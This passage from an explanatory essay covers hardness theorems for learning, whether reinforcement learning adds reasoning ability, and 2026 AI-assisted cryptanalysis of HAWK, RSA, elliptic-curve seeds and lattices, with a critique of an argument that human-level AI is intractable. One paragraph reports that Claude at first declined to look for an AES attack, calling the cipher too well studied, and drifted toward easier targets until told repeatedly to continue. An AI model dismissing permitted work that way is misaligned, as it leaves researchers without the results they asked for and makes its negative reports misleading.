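A worked answer is always right and a guess is right half the time, so if training keeps only the right answers, the odds of a worked answer double every round. Starting from 1%, the odds rise from 1:99 to 64:99 in six rounds, a probability of 39%. The worked answer becomes the model's most likely answer before then. After writing the first running parity, the model either continues, as in a worked answer (probability p), or stops, as in a guess of that same bit (probability (1 − p)/2), and continuing is more likely when p is above 1/3.

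Tsilivis and colleagues proved that, for a simplified model and a checker that also verifies the steps, the whole process takes polynomial time unless worked answers are exponentially rare in the original data. In most of their experiments, checking only the final bit was enough.

The model must first learn to write out the steps before reinforcement learning can help. When the task was multiplying two five-digit numbers, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the model's preferred answers from almost zero to almost 100%. With seven-digit numbers and worked steps in only 10% of the data, the model never learned the steps in pretraining, and attempts at reinforcement learning failed.

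For a secret parity, somebody who knew the secret would still have to write the worked answers, though reinforcement learning reduces the number needed.

### Exploring an unfamiliar environment

Acting in an unfamiliar environment can be harder than prediction, because an agent may be unable to determine what state it is in. A model that writes out a solution doesn't have this problem, since it can read everything it has written.

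*Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) studies environments in which the agent's observations are complicated but only a small hidden state matters. For example, a robot might see detailed camera images when only the room it is in matters. Each image contains enough information to identify the room, but the robot doesn't know how to identify it.

In the prediction task, a learner sees images with labels that depend only on the room, plus noise, and must learn to predict the average label for a new image. In the exploration task, it must find ways of acting that between them reach every reachable room. For any fixed power, Golowich and colleagues constructed environments in which exploration takes longer than prediction by at least that power of the problem's size. The size includes the number of steps, actions and hidden states, and the logarithm of the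 number of possible rules for reading the images.

The proof uses noisy parities. The prediction task is no harder than solving them at a low noise level, while exploring these environments is at least as hard as solving them at a much higher noise level. The proof assumes that the difficulty of noisy parity grows faster than any polynomial as the labels get closer to coin flips. Under a related cryptographic assumption, an agent seeking rewards can also face a task that is provably infeasible even if it can call on a perfect solver for the prediction problem.

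These are worst-case environments, and exploration does reduce to prediction in several natural special cases. The result still matters for agents, because a model that can learn from a fixed dataset may be unable to gather that dataset itself.

### Does reinforcement learning only amplify?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) argued that current reinforcement learning methods only make a model better at finding solutions that its base model could already produce. Trained models did better on a single attempt, but with many attempts per problem the base models matched or outperformed them.

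Some later evidence is consistent with this. Cai and colleagues tested five models on mathematics problems and measured the share each could solve in at least one of 256 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered that share by an average of 0.5 percentage points.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, studied why reinforcement learning raised one small model's accuracy on competition problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the base model write the solutions but substituted the trained model's choice wherever the two models' preferred tokens differed, which was about 4% of the time. Accuracy reached 18.4%, which recovered 90.5% of the gain. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, produced 35% of the gain. But a method that favours tokens the base model already considers likely produced no consistent gain on these problems.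 Reinforcement learning had changed a few decisions that the base model usually gets wrong, so "amplify" is accurate only if it includes raising the probability of choices that the base model does not prefer.

The clearest counterexample comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers invented a programming language for puzzles about sorting robots, so no model could have seen it before. On one family of 100 test puzzles, the base model solved none, even with 128 attempts at each. Training that rewarded only fully correct programs made no progress. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed, which raised the rate of fully correct programs to less than 1%. When they switched back to the all-or-nothing reward, the model made little visible progress for about 450 training steps, then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

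Given those 12,800 failures, the base model's chance of success was probably below about 1 in 4,000 on average, though not necessarily zero. The model went from practically never carrying out the procedure to doing so reliably, which is more than "amplification" normally means. Partial credit made the difference because it let the model learn from programs that were only partly right.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides by arguing that making a model more reliable at each small step can give it a new ability to complete the whole task. A base model that gets each of 20 steps right 60% of the time can already do every step, but it completes all of them only about once in 27,000 attempts, so for practical purposes it can't do the whole task. If training raises its accuracy to 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time.

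Outside help can also increase the range of problems a model can solve. Cai and colleagues had a teacher model write solutions to 20 problems near or just beyond the student's limit, trained the student on them, and then applied reinforcement learning. They ran this cycle three times. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average. The method is partly chain-of-thought supervision, since the teacher supplied steps the student had not found.

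In these results, reinforcement learning works when the base model already has a non-negligible chance of producing the right steps, or when the task breaks into parts that someone can check or reward separately, as with short cases and partial credit. Recovering a random AES key from encrypted blocks meets neither condition if the cipher is sound. A guess is right with probability 1/2^128, and only someone who has the key can tell whether part of a guess is correct. Finding a weakness in a poorly designed cipher is different, because a model trained on the research literature may already give each step of a suitable attack a reasonable probability.

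## What changes when AI systems do cryptanalysis by reasoning?

A human cryptanalyst uses more than a cipher's inputs and outputs. She reads the specification and earlier papers, looks for a weakness, writes a program to exploit it and tests the program on a small version of the cipher. AI models that write and run code can now work the same way, and in 2026 they began to find attacks that experts had missed.

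If a hardness assumption is true, it limits a model that does cryptanalysis by reasoning as much as it limits gradient descent, because the model, together with the papers, programs and experiments it uses, is also an algorithm.

We believe that a particular function is one-way because attempts to break it have failed. If a fast attack exists, that belief was always false, and an AI system that searches better may be the first to find the attack. Reasoning is a much better test of such beliefs than training on examples, which is a poor test because networks struggle even with insecure generators.

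What an attack implies depends on which belief it refutes. Suppose the designers of a scheme claim that breaking one key takes 2^64 operations. A faster attack can refute that claim even if the mathematical problem behind the scheme still gets exponentially harder as the keys grow. Even if that problem turned out to be easy at every size, other one-way functions could still exist.

### HAWK: a wrong assumption about a young scheme

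A digital signature proves who produced a message. Only the holder of a private key can sign, but anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. HAWK is a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. It uses lattices, which are regular grids of points, in hundreds of dimensions. In effect, the public key describes a rotated copy of a simple grid, and the private key is the rotation.

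NIST was considering HAWK as a future standard, and the scheme had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a much faster attack. Mathematicians had already proved that a certain kind of symmetry in a lattice would make such an attack possible, but it was unsettled whether anyone could find such a symmetry in HAWK's lattice until Claude found one.

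For HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, the expected number of operations needed to recover a private key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) puts the running time at about 3 hours 42 minutes on a 96-core server. Larger versions remain impractical to attack. Finding the attack took about 60 hours and $100,000 in usage costs, which an attacker would pay only once.

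Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew the scheme the next day, as Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. No working system had to change, because HAWK was still experimental.

The new attack still takes exponential time, but it roughly halves the effective length of the key. Doubling the key size would restore the original security but make the scheme much less appealing. Finding the rotation between two lattices may therefore still be as hard as theorists need it to be. The mistake was to assume that this particular lattice offered no useful shortcut.

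Young schemes also failed before AI models could do this work. An attack broke SIKE, an earlier candidate in NIST's search for post-quantum standards, in an hour on a laptop. The HAWK attack is new in how little expertise it required from the researcher, who had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management. Several copies of the model worked in parallel. One rejected the key idea as infeasible, and another then made it work.

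### RSA: a known method on more hardware

On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of the software company Cognition announced the factors of an 862-bit number from a list of public RSA challenges. The previous record, 829 bits, had stood since 2020. Early accounts of Lu's method conflicted, and Hall reported in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that Lu had seemingly used no AI. Ivezic later credited Cognition's coding agent, Devin. On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude and published the two primes in *RSA-896* (2026).

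Claude's main contribution was to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the computation took ten days and about 30 processor-years. According to *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026), it ran on up to 2,048 processors in the gaps between other jobs, and Weis said the work did not make the underlying method meaningfully faster.

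That method is the general number field sieve, the best one known for large numbers on ordinary computers. Its running time for a number N grows roughly as

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

This is more than any polynomial in the number of bits but much less than exponential. Scaling the formula to Weis's 30 processor-years gives rough estimates for other sizes:

| Size of N | Difficulty compared with 896 bits | Processor-years |
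|---|---|---|
| 829 bits | 0.15 | 4.5 |
| 896 bits | 1 | 30 |
| 1,024 bits | 30 | 900 |
| 2,048 bits | 35 billion | 1 trillion |

The new record is only about seven times as hard as the old one. Breaking a 1,024-bit key would take 2,048 processors a little over five months. This supports Weis's warning that many organisations with large data centres could now break old keys of that size. Breaking a 2,048-bit key, the usual minimum today, would take a million processors about a million years. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks the question, gives the same ratio of about 35 billion.

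Coding agents therefore extended the practical limit on factoring without changing how fast the running time grows with the size of the number. The learning-hardness theorems that assume RSA is secure depend on that growth rate, so these records do not affect them. A new factoring method with a smaller exponent would weaken the theorems, and a polynomial-time method would make their assumption false.

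### The elliptic-curve seeds: a value that was never random

Many systems encrypt and sign with elliptic curves, which are equations with useful arithmetic properties. Each user has a secret random key, but the curve is public and shared. NIST published a widely used set of curves in 2000. For each curve, a hash function turned a number called a seed into part of the equation.

In 2023, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty to anyone who could explain these seeds. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied them, and an employee, Jerry Solinas, had apparently generated them in 1997. Some people suspected a backdoor, since an agency that knew of a secret weakness in some curves could have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve. Solinas had died earlier in 2023 and could not be asked how he made the seeds, but according to *Bounty to Recover NIST’s Elliptic Curve Seeds*,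 he was rumoured to have hashed English sentences.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that an internal Claude model had found, in under half an hour, that the curves' seeds came from an ordinary random-number generator started from the computer's clock. Valsorda reproduced the result.

A 160-bit seed has about 1.5 × 10^48 possible values, far too many to search. People had tried sentences as candidates, but the seed came from a generator started with the time on a clock. A clock that counts seconds has only about 32 million values in a year, and the generator turns each starting time into one fixed sequence. Anyone who guesses the right generator can therefore try a year's worth of starting times very quickly.

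The hardness theorems assume a random key. These seeds were clock readings, so the theorems never applied to them, however random they looked, and the model did not have to break a secure generator.

The discovery did not break anyone's encryption, because the seeds were already public. It makes a backdoor much less plausible, since a generator tied to the clock leaves far less room to look for a weak curve. But when a secret key comes from a guessable source, the same kind of search recovers the key, and a model that is good at guessing how programmers behave could find many such keys without new mathematics.

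### Changes to the theorists' assumptions

Learning theorists usually rely on assumptions about whole families of problems rather than on individual products. AI models changed several of these assumptions in the autumn of 2026.

The 1999 Exponential Time Hypothesis held that solving logic puzzles with n yes-or-no variables takes time exponential in n in the worst case. OpenAI and Anthropic both announced refutations on 26 October. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that Anthropic's algorithm beats exhaustive search only on puzzles with more than 10^10000 variables. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the faster version of OpenAI's algorithm searches exhaustively on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits.

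Every theorem that relied on the hypothesis is therefore no longer proven, but no puzzle that fits in a computer's memory has become easier to solve. The theorems' conclusions may still be true, and some may follow from weaker assumptions.

Theorists use local generators, in which each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed, to show that very simple formulae are hard to learn. Finding the seed of such a generator is a logic puzzle of the kind the new algorithms solve, so the strong assumption that this takes fully exponential time is now false. The usual assumption, that it takes more than polynomial time, has not been refuted. The refutation changes little for noisy parity, because the best known algorithm was already slightly faster than exponential.

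More has changed for lattice problems. Structured lattices, unlike unstructured ones, have a repeating algebraic pattern that allows short keys and fast computation. Kyber uses a structured kind called module lattices. In November Anthropic gave several cryptographers new results on both structured and unstructured lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers that examines reported breaks, evaluates these results in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

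The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves some module-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, n^O(log n), where n measures the size of each structured part. For n = 1024, n^(log₂ n) is 2^100, while an algorithm that takes 2^n steps would need 2^1024.

Kyber uses n = 256, for which n^(log₂ n) is only 2^64, but the formula leaves out large constants. CIRG estimates that the attack on Kyber's smallest version would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, vastly more than the best earlier attacks, which are already out of reach. Kyber also reaches its higher security levels by adding more structured parts while keeping n at 256, so it does not gain the larger n that would give the new algorithm its advantage. CIRG expects improvements soon, but it is unclear whether they will reduce the number of operations needed at practical sizes.

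Quasi-polynomial time is still more than polynomial time, so the assumption that no polynomial-time algorithm exists has not been refuted, even for quantum computers. Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream lattice systems for ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Other results in the set strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. This supports theorems based on them, such as the proof that correct worked steps from two sources can be useless to a learner.

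AI has also proved hardness conjectures. In October OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is NP-hard to find an approximate answer even slightly better than standard methods give (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). Neither this proof nor the proof of VP ≠ VNP shows that one-way functions exist.

### Have long-studied ciphers stood?

Until December 2026, the public evidence mostly favoured the view that the successful attacks hit a young scheme, small keys or a careless choice of random numbers, while full-size ciphers that experts had studied for decades survived. The other possible conclusion from these cases, that hardness assumptions deserve much less confidence than they used to, was less well supported.

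Claude Mythos Preview sped up an attack on a version of AES-128 with 7 of the usual 10 rounds by a factor of 200 to 800. The attacker must still obtain the encryptions of about 2^105 chosen inputs, which would take over a quadrillion years at a billion per second. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green considers the AES and HAWK results very different in quality.

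Claude made a larger advance on LEA, a cipher for small devices. The best earlier attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of inputs and 2^86 operations. Claude's attack needs fewer than 2^30 encrypted inputs and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The full cipher remains unbroken. The size of the improvement suggests that experts had not looked very hard at the 13-round version, despite the cipher's age.

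Claude's discovery of the AES attack also shows how negative results can mislead. Claude first replied that the cipher was too well studied to yield anything. If the researcher had stopped there, the experiment would have looked like evidence that no better attack existed. The researcher had to tell Claude repeatedly to look for new ideas and not to switch to an easier target. Claude found the main idea about three days into its work on the seven-round version, after producing several hundred million tokens. Two researchers then spent nearly a month confirming the result.

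On December 2, the NSA urged operators of sensitive government systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, after private warnings from AI companies (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies described no immediate threat to the public, withheld their methods, and said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. This suggests that the weaknesses are in the systems those standards replace, chiefly RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography.

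Outside experts disagree about the details. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, because the NSA told operators to look for systems that use them but still accepts RSA and a larger curve as stopgaps. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, finds this less convincing because the agency's earlier guidance already specified the same larger curve and RSA with long keys. According to Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and advised people to assume the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves.

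The size of the weakness matters as much as its location. A fall from 128-bit to 110-bit security would be a serious discovery but would leave keys infeasible to break, whereas at 60 bits breaking them would be feasible. int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) points out that, as of 4 December, no public paper had settled how large the weakness is. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

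The disclosure badly weakens the argument that long study makes a scheme safe. Cryptographers have studied RSA since the 1970s and elliptic curves since the 1980s, yet the models helped find something new in the cryptography now in use. Algebraic structure may be a better guide to risk than age. Public-key systems need such structure to work, but attackers can exploit it. The attack on HAWK used a symmetry in its lattice, and the new algorithm for module lattices uses the structure of those lattices. AES and unstructured lattices have less structure, and the published AI attacks have made little progress against them. However, this pattern is based on a handful of cases, and one good idea could produce an exception.

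Public evidence is also becoming less informative. int08h quotes a report that OpenAI's research chief told staff in November to stop using its AI on mathematics that might break cryptography, including factoring and lattice problems. Both companies now restrict access to what they have found. In future, if no attack has been published, it may be because nobody found one, nobody was allowed to look, or the finders kept it secret.

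If an AI system breaks a cryptographic assumption, the effect on learning theory depends on which one. Breaking elliptic-curve cryptography would leave the main learning-hardness theorems intact, because none of them relies on it. A fast factoring algorithm would matter more, because the standard hardness proofs for finite automata and simple threshold circuits rely on RSA or factoring. Theorists would have to replace them, where possible, with proofs based on lattices or another assumption. Even if every public-key system were broken, one-way functions that lack the structure those systems use could remain secure, and general circuits would then still be impossible to learn efficiently.

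## Do hardness theorems rule out human-level AI learned from data?

People cannot break the AES cipher unaided, so a model could match human abilities without breaking it. The hardness theorems would limit human-level AI only if they also covered what people do every day, such as holding a conversation, planning a trip or recognising a face. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that learning from data to behave like a person is also intractable.

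"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" accepts that thinking is a form of computation and argues that cognitive scientists should use computational ideas to build theories of the mind. It denies that developers can recreate a mind by training programs on human data. It concludes that any system built this way in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which looks like a mind but goes wrong in an enormous number of situations.

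### Dr. Ingenia's problem

The proof is about a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw examples of human behaviour from a probability distribution D, as many as time allows. Each example pairs a situation, written as a string of n bits, with something a person might do in it, written as another string. The data contain no errors or sampling bias, and Dr. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

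The goal is a program A, no longer than a set limit K, that behaves somewhat like a person. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set of behaviours a person might show in situation s. The program must satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and a person might show 10 of them in any given situation, guessing succeeds 1% of the time. The program has to beat this rate by a margin ε(n), which may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to find such a program every time, as long as the chance of finding one also shrinks no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

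Van Rooij and colleagues set this standard low on purpose. They reason that if even this standard is infeasible to meet with perfect data, building human-like AI from real data must be harder still.

### The proof

The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver is given a size limit k and labelled examples, each an n-bit input with a label of 0 or 1. The solver must decide whether some efficient program of size at most k predicts every label correctly, or whether no program of that size does noticeably better than flipping a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

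The two cases are very different, but Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling them apart is NP-hard. No efficient method can do it unless every NP problem has an efficient randomised algorithm, which few experts expect. The proof that the problem is intractable therefore depends on the unproved assumption that some NP problems have no such algorithm, although van Rooij and colleagues describe it as provably intractable.

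If Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learner, anyone could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. They would treat the inputs as situations and the labels as behaviours, set K equal to k, run the learner several times, test each resulting program on fresh examples, and keep the best one. That program should beat chance if a perfect program exists, and it can't if no program of the allowed size beats chance. The test therefore reveals which case is true, much as a learner for a pseudorandom function reveals what is in the sealed box.

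The whole argument runs as follows.

1. Human thinking is computation, so some program produces human behaviour.
2. Building human-like AI from data means solving Dr. Ingenia's problem, and real conditions only make it harder.
3. An efficient solution to Dr. Ingenia's problem would efficiently solve Perfect-vs-Chance.
4. No efficient method solves Perfect-vs-Chance.
5. So nobody can build human-like AI from data in a feasible amount of time.

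One easily repaired weakness is that the proof requires the learner's program to be no larger than k. Developers don't need the smallest possible model, and a larger program might predict the labels even when no small one can. Using pseudorandom functions would fix this, because they are hard to learn whatever form the learner's program takes. The argument would then assume that one-way functions exist, which is a stronger but still standard assumption.

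### Human data or any data?

The serious flaw is that D changes meaning during the argument, as Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. When van Rooij and colleagues describe Dr. Ingenia's task, D is the distribution of human behaviour. In the proof, D can be any distribution that an efficient program can generate, because the learner has to work on whatever examples Perfect-vs-Chance supplies. Those examples may have nothing to do with people, so a learner could do well on human behaviour but fail on them, and it could not then be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance.

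The appendix to the original paper requires a learner that succeeds "regardless of the distribution". The proof works under that requirement, but it then shows only that some efficiently computable functions are not efficiently learnable, which theorists have essentially known since Valiant's 1984 paper.

Guerzhoy shows a problem with the theorem by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Every step of the proof still applies, so it would also imply that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable, yet neural networks have done it well since 2012.

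The same substitution works for much easier tasks, such as deciding whether a picture's average brightness is below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. There are 2^80,000 possible greyscale pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, but a learner that only looks for a cut-off in average brightness needs about 500 random examples to reach 99% accuracy. A task with a huge number of possible situations can still be easy to learn if a simple rule covers them.

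Van Rooij has stressed that the theorem covers only distributions that an efficient process can generate, not arbitrary ones. Guerzhoy replies that this excludes too little, because an efficient program can generate examples whose labels come from a cryptographic hash function, and nobody has shown that human behaviour contains anything similar. He compares the argument to calling a particular logic puzzle hard because logic puzzles in general are NP-hard, when that puzzle may be easy, for example if each of its constraints involves only two variables.

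The low standard is another problem for the theorem, because a simple program can meet it. Suppose the behaviours are yes-or-no answers, and a tenth of the questions ask whether one number is larger than another. A program that answers those correctly and guesses the rest is right 55% of the time, however long the other questions are. That is far enough above chance to meet Dr. Ingenia's standard. If the theorem applied to real human behaviour, it would rule out programs like this one. Van Rooij and colleagues nevertheless maintain that existing AI systems fall short of the standard.

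Some human behaviour is as hard to predict as a cipher, because a person can encrypt messages by hand under a secret key. Guerzhoy considers whether such cases could repair the proof. If the data include the person's working, learning may become easy. If the data leave out the working and the key, no learner can predict the encrypted messages. But other people can't predict them either, so a system could fail this test and still be as capable as any human being.

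### Human-like is not the same as human-level

Guerzhoy also objects that nobody can prove a theorem about "human-like" behaviour without defining it precisely. Van Rooij and colleagues use "human-like" and "human-level" almost interchangeably, but in Dr. Ingenia's problem, success means doing what a person might do, including making mistakes. Most people who try to multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads get the answer wrong. A program that always gets it right is better than a person at this task but is not human-like.

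A proof that machines can't closely imitate people would not settle whether machines can do people's work. An AI system that was much better than people at many tasks would be less human-like for that reason. Cognitive scientists who want to understand the mind have good reason to care how human-like a system is, but forecasters of capabilities mainly want to know how well it performs.

### Learners with a head start

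Every learning method has an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some rules over others that fit the data equally well. A convolutional network, for example, looks for the same small patterns everywhere in a picture. This suits photographs, because a cat looks much the same in the left corner as in the right. Guerzhoy argues that a proof about human-level AI would have to deal with the possibility that some inductive bias, perhaps still undiscovered, suits human behaviour just as well.

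The "no free lunch" theorems, which Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) include in their survey *Impossibility Results in AI*, don't rule out human-level AI learned from data. They show that, averaged over all possible problems, every learning method does equally well and no inductive bias is better than another. But for nearly all of those problems, the correct labels are indistinguishable from coin flips. As segyges points out in *Counting arguments and AI*, people don't pick their problems at random from all the possible ones, and the problems they do pick tend to resemble one another.

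Inductive bias also raises a more basic problem for the theorem. Hardness theorems apply to families of functions, not to a single fixed function. Van Rooij and colleagues assume that some program produces human behaviour, and they allow that it may be efficient. If it is, a learner with that program built in immediately solves Dr. Ingenia's problem for human data. Nobody knows how to write this learner, but its existence is enough to make the problem tractable in the theorem's sense. So the theorem could not be true of human behaviour alone, even given a perfect description of that behaviour.

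Repairing this argument would require a family of possible minds, of which the human mind is a typical member. Perhaps the brain's structure is like a long secret key produced by evolution, and behaviour reveals too little about it for any feasible learner to reconstruct it. But a cipher is secure because an almost correct key is no more useful than a wrong one. Evolution works through small improvements, so it could hardly have found a structure that was useless until it was complete. This suggests that human abilities, unlike ciphers and parities, can be useful when only partly right. It isn't a proof, because evolution selected for survival, not for accurate prediction of what people do.

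Guerzhoy (2026) uses evolution differently in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, arguing that if no efficient physical process can produce creatures with human-level language, then either P = NP or the Earth was exponentially lucky. This is a good reply to the claim in van Rooij and colleagues' abstract that creating human-level systems is intractable in itself. It is a weaker reply to their claim about learning from data, because evolution did not work from a record of human behaviour. Intractability also concerns how the required resources grow with the size of the problem. The human brain is a single case of a fixed size, and evolution may have had very large resources to produce it.

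Guerzhoy's critique has since appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that published the theorem. In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest (2026) repeat that training AI systems to human-level cognition is intractable, and write that the sun will die out before anyone manages it. They don't answer the objection about the distribution. The theorem is correct about learners that must handle every distribution, but its extension to human behaviour remains unproven.

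Van Rooij and colleagues also wanted to refute the claim that human-level AI is inevitable, and this narrower objection still holds. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved human-level AI is inevitable, and no theorem guarantees that training will produce any particular ability.

### Is complexity no bar to AI?

Some people draw nearly the opposite lesson from complexity theory. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* responds to critics who think that AI will stay weak because many problems quickly become harder as they grow, so extra computing power helps less and less. Gwern thinks this argument relies on many questionable premises and ignores additional resources, constant factors, and the large returns that a small advantage in intelligence can bring. *10 quick takes about AGI* similarly argues that complexity results place no practical bound on what AI or people can do, because they mostly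 describe how fully general solutions behave as problems grow without limit.

A company that has a 55% chance of winning each of 101 independent contests will win a majority of them about 84% of the time. So a tenfold increase in computing power may let a company beat its competitors consistently, even if the increase improves each decision only slightly.

Several methods can give useful results on a hard problem without fully solving it. Ciphers are a good test of these methods' limits, because cryptographers design ciphers to resist most of them.

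| Way around the hardness | Where it helps | Against a sound cipher with a random 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| Accept an approximate answer | A delivery route 2% longer than the shortest is nearly as good | A key with one wrong bit produces nonsense |
| Solve only typical cases | Many real timetables are far easier to arrange than the worst ones | Random keys are the typical case, and they are hard |
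| Use more or faster computers | A simulation that took a day finishes in minutes | A million times more computation leaves 2^108 operations |
| Change the problem | A warehouse can put barcodes on boxes instead of teaching robots to recognise them | An attacker can steal the key or find out how somebody generated it |

A cipher's designer can cancel any fixed increase in an attacker's computing power by adding a few bits to the key. Going from 128 bits to 256 adds little work for the user but squares the attacker's work. Constant factors matter only when a key is close to what attackers can break, as 1,024-bit RSA keys now are.

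Changing the problem works against ciphers because the theorems apply only to a function, not to the people and machines that use it. The model that explained the elliptic-curve seeds did so by identifying how someone had made them.

So Gwern's essay *Complexity no bar to AI* is right about AI in general, but complexity does bar some particular feats. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the essay sensibly suggested that the average difficulty of finding an approximate answer is a fairly good guide to what AI will manage, and a better one than the worst-case difficulty of finding an exact answer, which is a poor guide. By that measure, most everyday work looks feasible, but breaking a sound cipher does not.

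Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, prefers to reason about AI's limits from computational hardness because "intelligence" has no technical definition. This works better for a target such as AES, where a more intelligent attacker gains nothing unless a shortcut exists. But this kind of hardness applies equally to people. The limit it sets can be far above human ability, so it gives no reason to expect AI to stop at or below the human level.

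### What would a valid proof need?

Brcic and Yampolskiy found that some impossibility theorems about AI are too specific or contain implicit assumptions that limit their use. A convincing proof about human-level learning would have to avoid both faults. The problems with the Ingenia Theorem show roughly what such a proof would need.

To show from hardness theorems that AI cannot reach human level by learning from data, someone would first have to identify a mathematical property that makes data hard to learn from, and then give evidence that human behaviour has it. For example, they might show that ordinary conversation depends on a hidden pseudorandom function whose key nobody writes down. The evidence would have to come partly from psychology, because mathematics alone cannot establish how people behave.

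To be useful, the standard of success would also need to be one that most people meet and simple programs don't. Beating chance wouldn't be enough, since the program that compares numbers does that. Reproducing a person's exact words would be too much to require, since another person couldn't do it either.

The proof would have to cover all the information developers can use. Dr. Ingenia sees only situations and behaviours, but real developers also have textbooks, worked solutions, code and answers that a computer can check. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that building abilities separately and then combining them can't get around their theorem, since that would solve a problem they have proved intractable. But separate data for each ability are an extra input that Dr. Ingenia doesn't have. Extra inputs like this can remove the hardness altogether, as worked steps do for noisy parities.

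Finally, the proof would need concrete numbers. Human abilities have a fixed size, so it would have to show that any learner developers might plausibly build would need more computation than they can afford, not just that the computation required grows quickly. Nobody can yet prove such a bound even for AES, which has a complete public description, and a proof for human behaviour, which has no such description, is much further off.

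Van Rooij and colleagues listed reasoning, problem-solving and language among the capacities that no system built in the short run could match. By late 2026, AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI had proved VP ≠ VNP, as Aaronson reported, and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as Voss reported. Claude had also found the attack on HAWK that expert reviewers had missed. In each case, AI solved a problem that the best human specialists had not. An impossibility proof could still be consistent with these results if it required a machine to solve problems the way people do, or to make the same mistakes, but it would then imply very little about what AI systems will be able to do.

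## How should hardness results enter a capability forecast?

Hardness theorems limit some abilities, but they put no general limit on human-level AI. A forecaster can usually tell whether they limit a given ability by asking five questions.

1. Does success depend on a random secret that the model won't have, and how many values could the secret plausibly take? A 128-bit key derived from a clock that counts seconds has only about 25 bits of randomness if the attacker knows the year.
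2. Can someone make the training data without that secret? If so, the data contain only stored computation. Data from the secret's owner, from a laboratory or from nature may contain results that the learner could never have computed.
3. Does anyone supply intermediate steps, or feedback that improves when an answer is partly right?
4. Are typical cases hard, or only the worst ones?
5. How big is the actual problem, and how much computation does the best known method need at that size?

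The answers for five possible forecasts are very different.

| Ability | Random secret | Source of data | Steps or partial feedback | Which cases are hard | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recover an AES-128 key from known plaintexts | 128 bits | The key's owner | None | Typical ones | 2^128 possible keys |
| Predict NumPy's random numbers | A seed, which the design does not protect | Anyone, using other seeds | A published attack | None, given that attack | At most 20,000 processor-hours |
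| Multiply long numbers in one pass | None | Anyone | Both | No cryptographic hardness | Depends on the number of digits |
| Find a flaw in a new signature scheme | Random keys, but a public design | Papers, code and home-made test keys | Attacks on small versions | Unknown | Smallest version first |
| Predict a protein's structure | None | Experiments and evolution | Both | Worst cases, in simple models | Often a few hundred units |

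### Five forecasts

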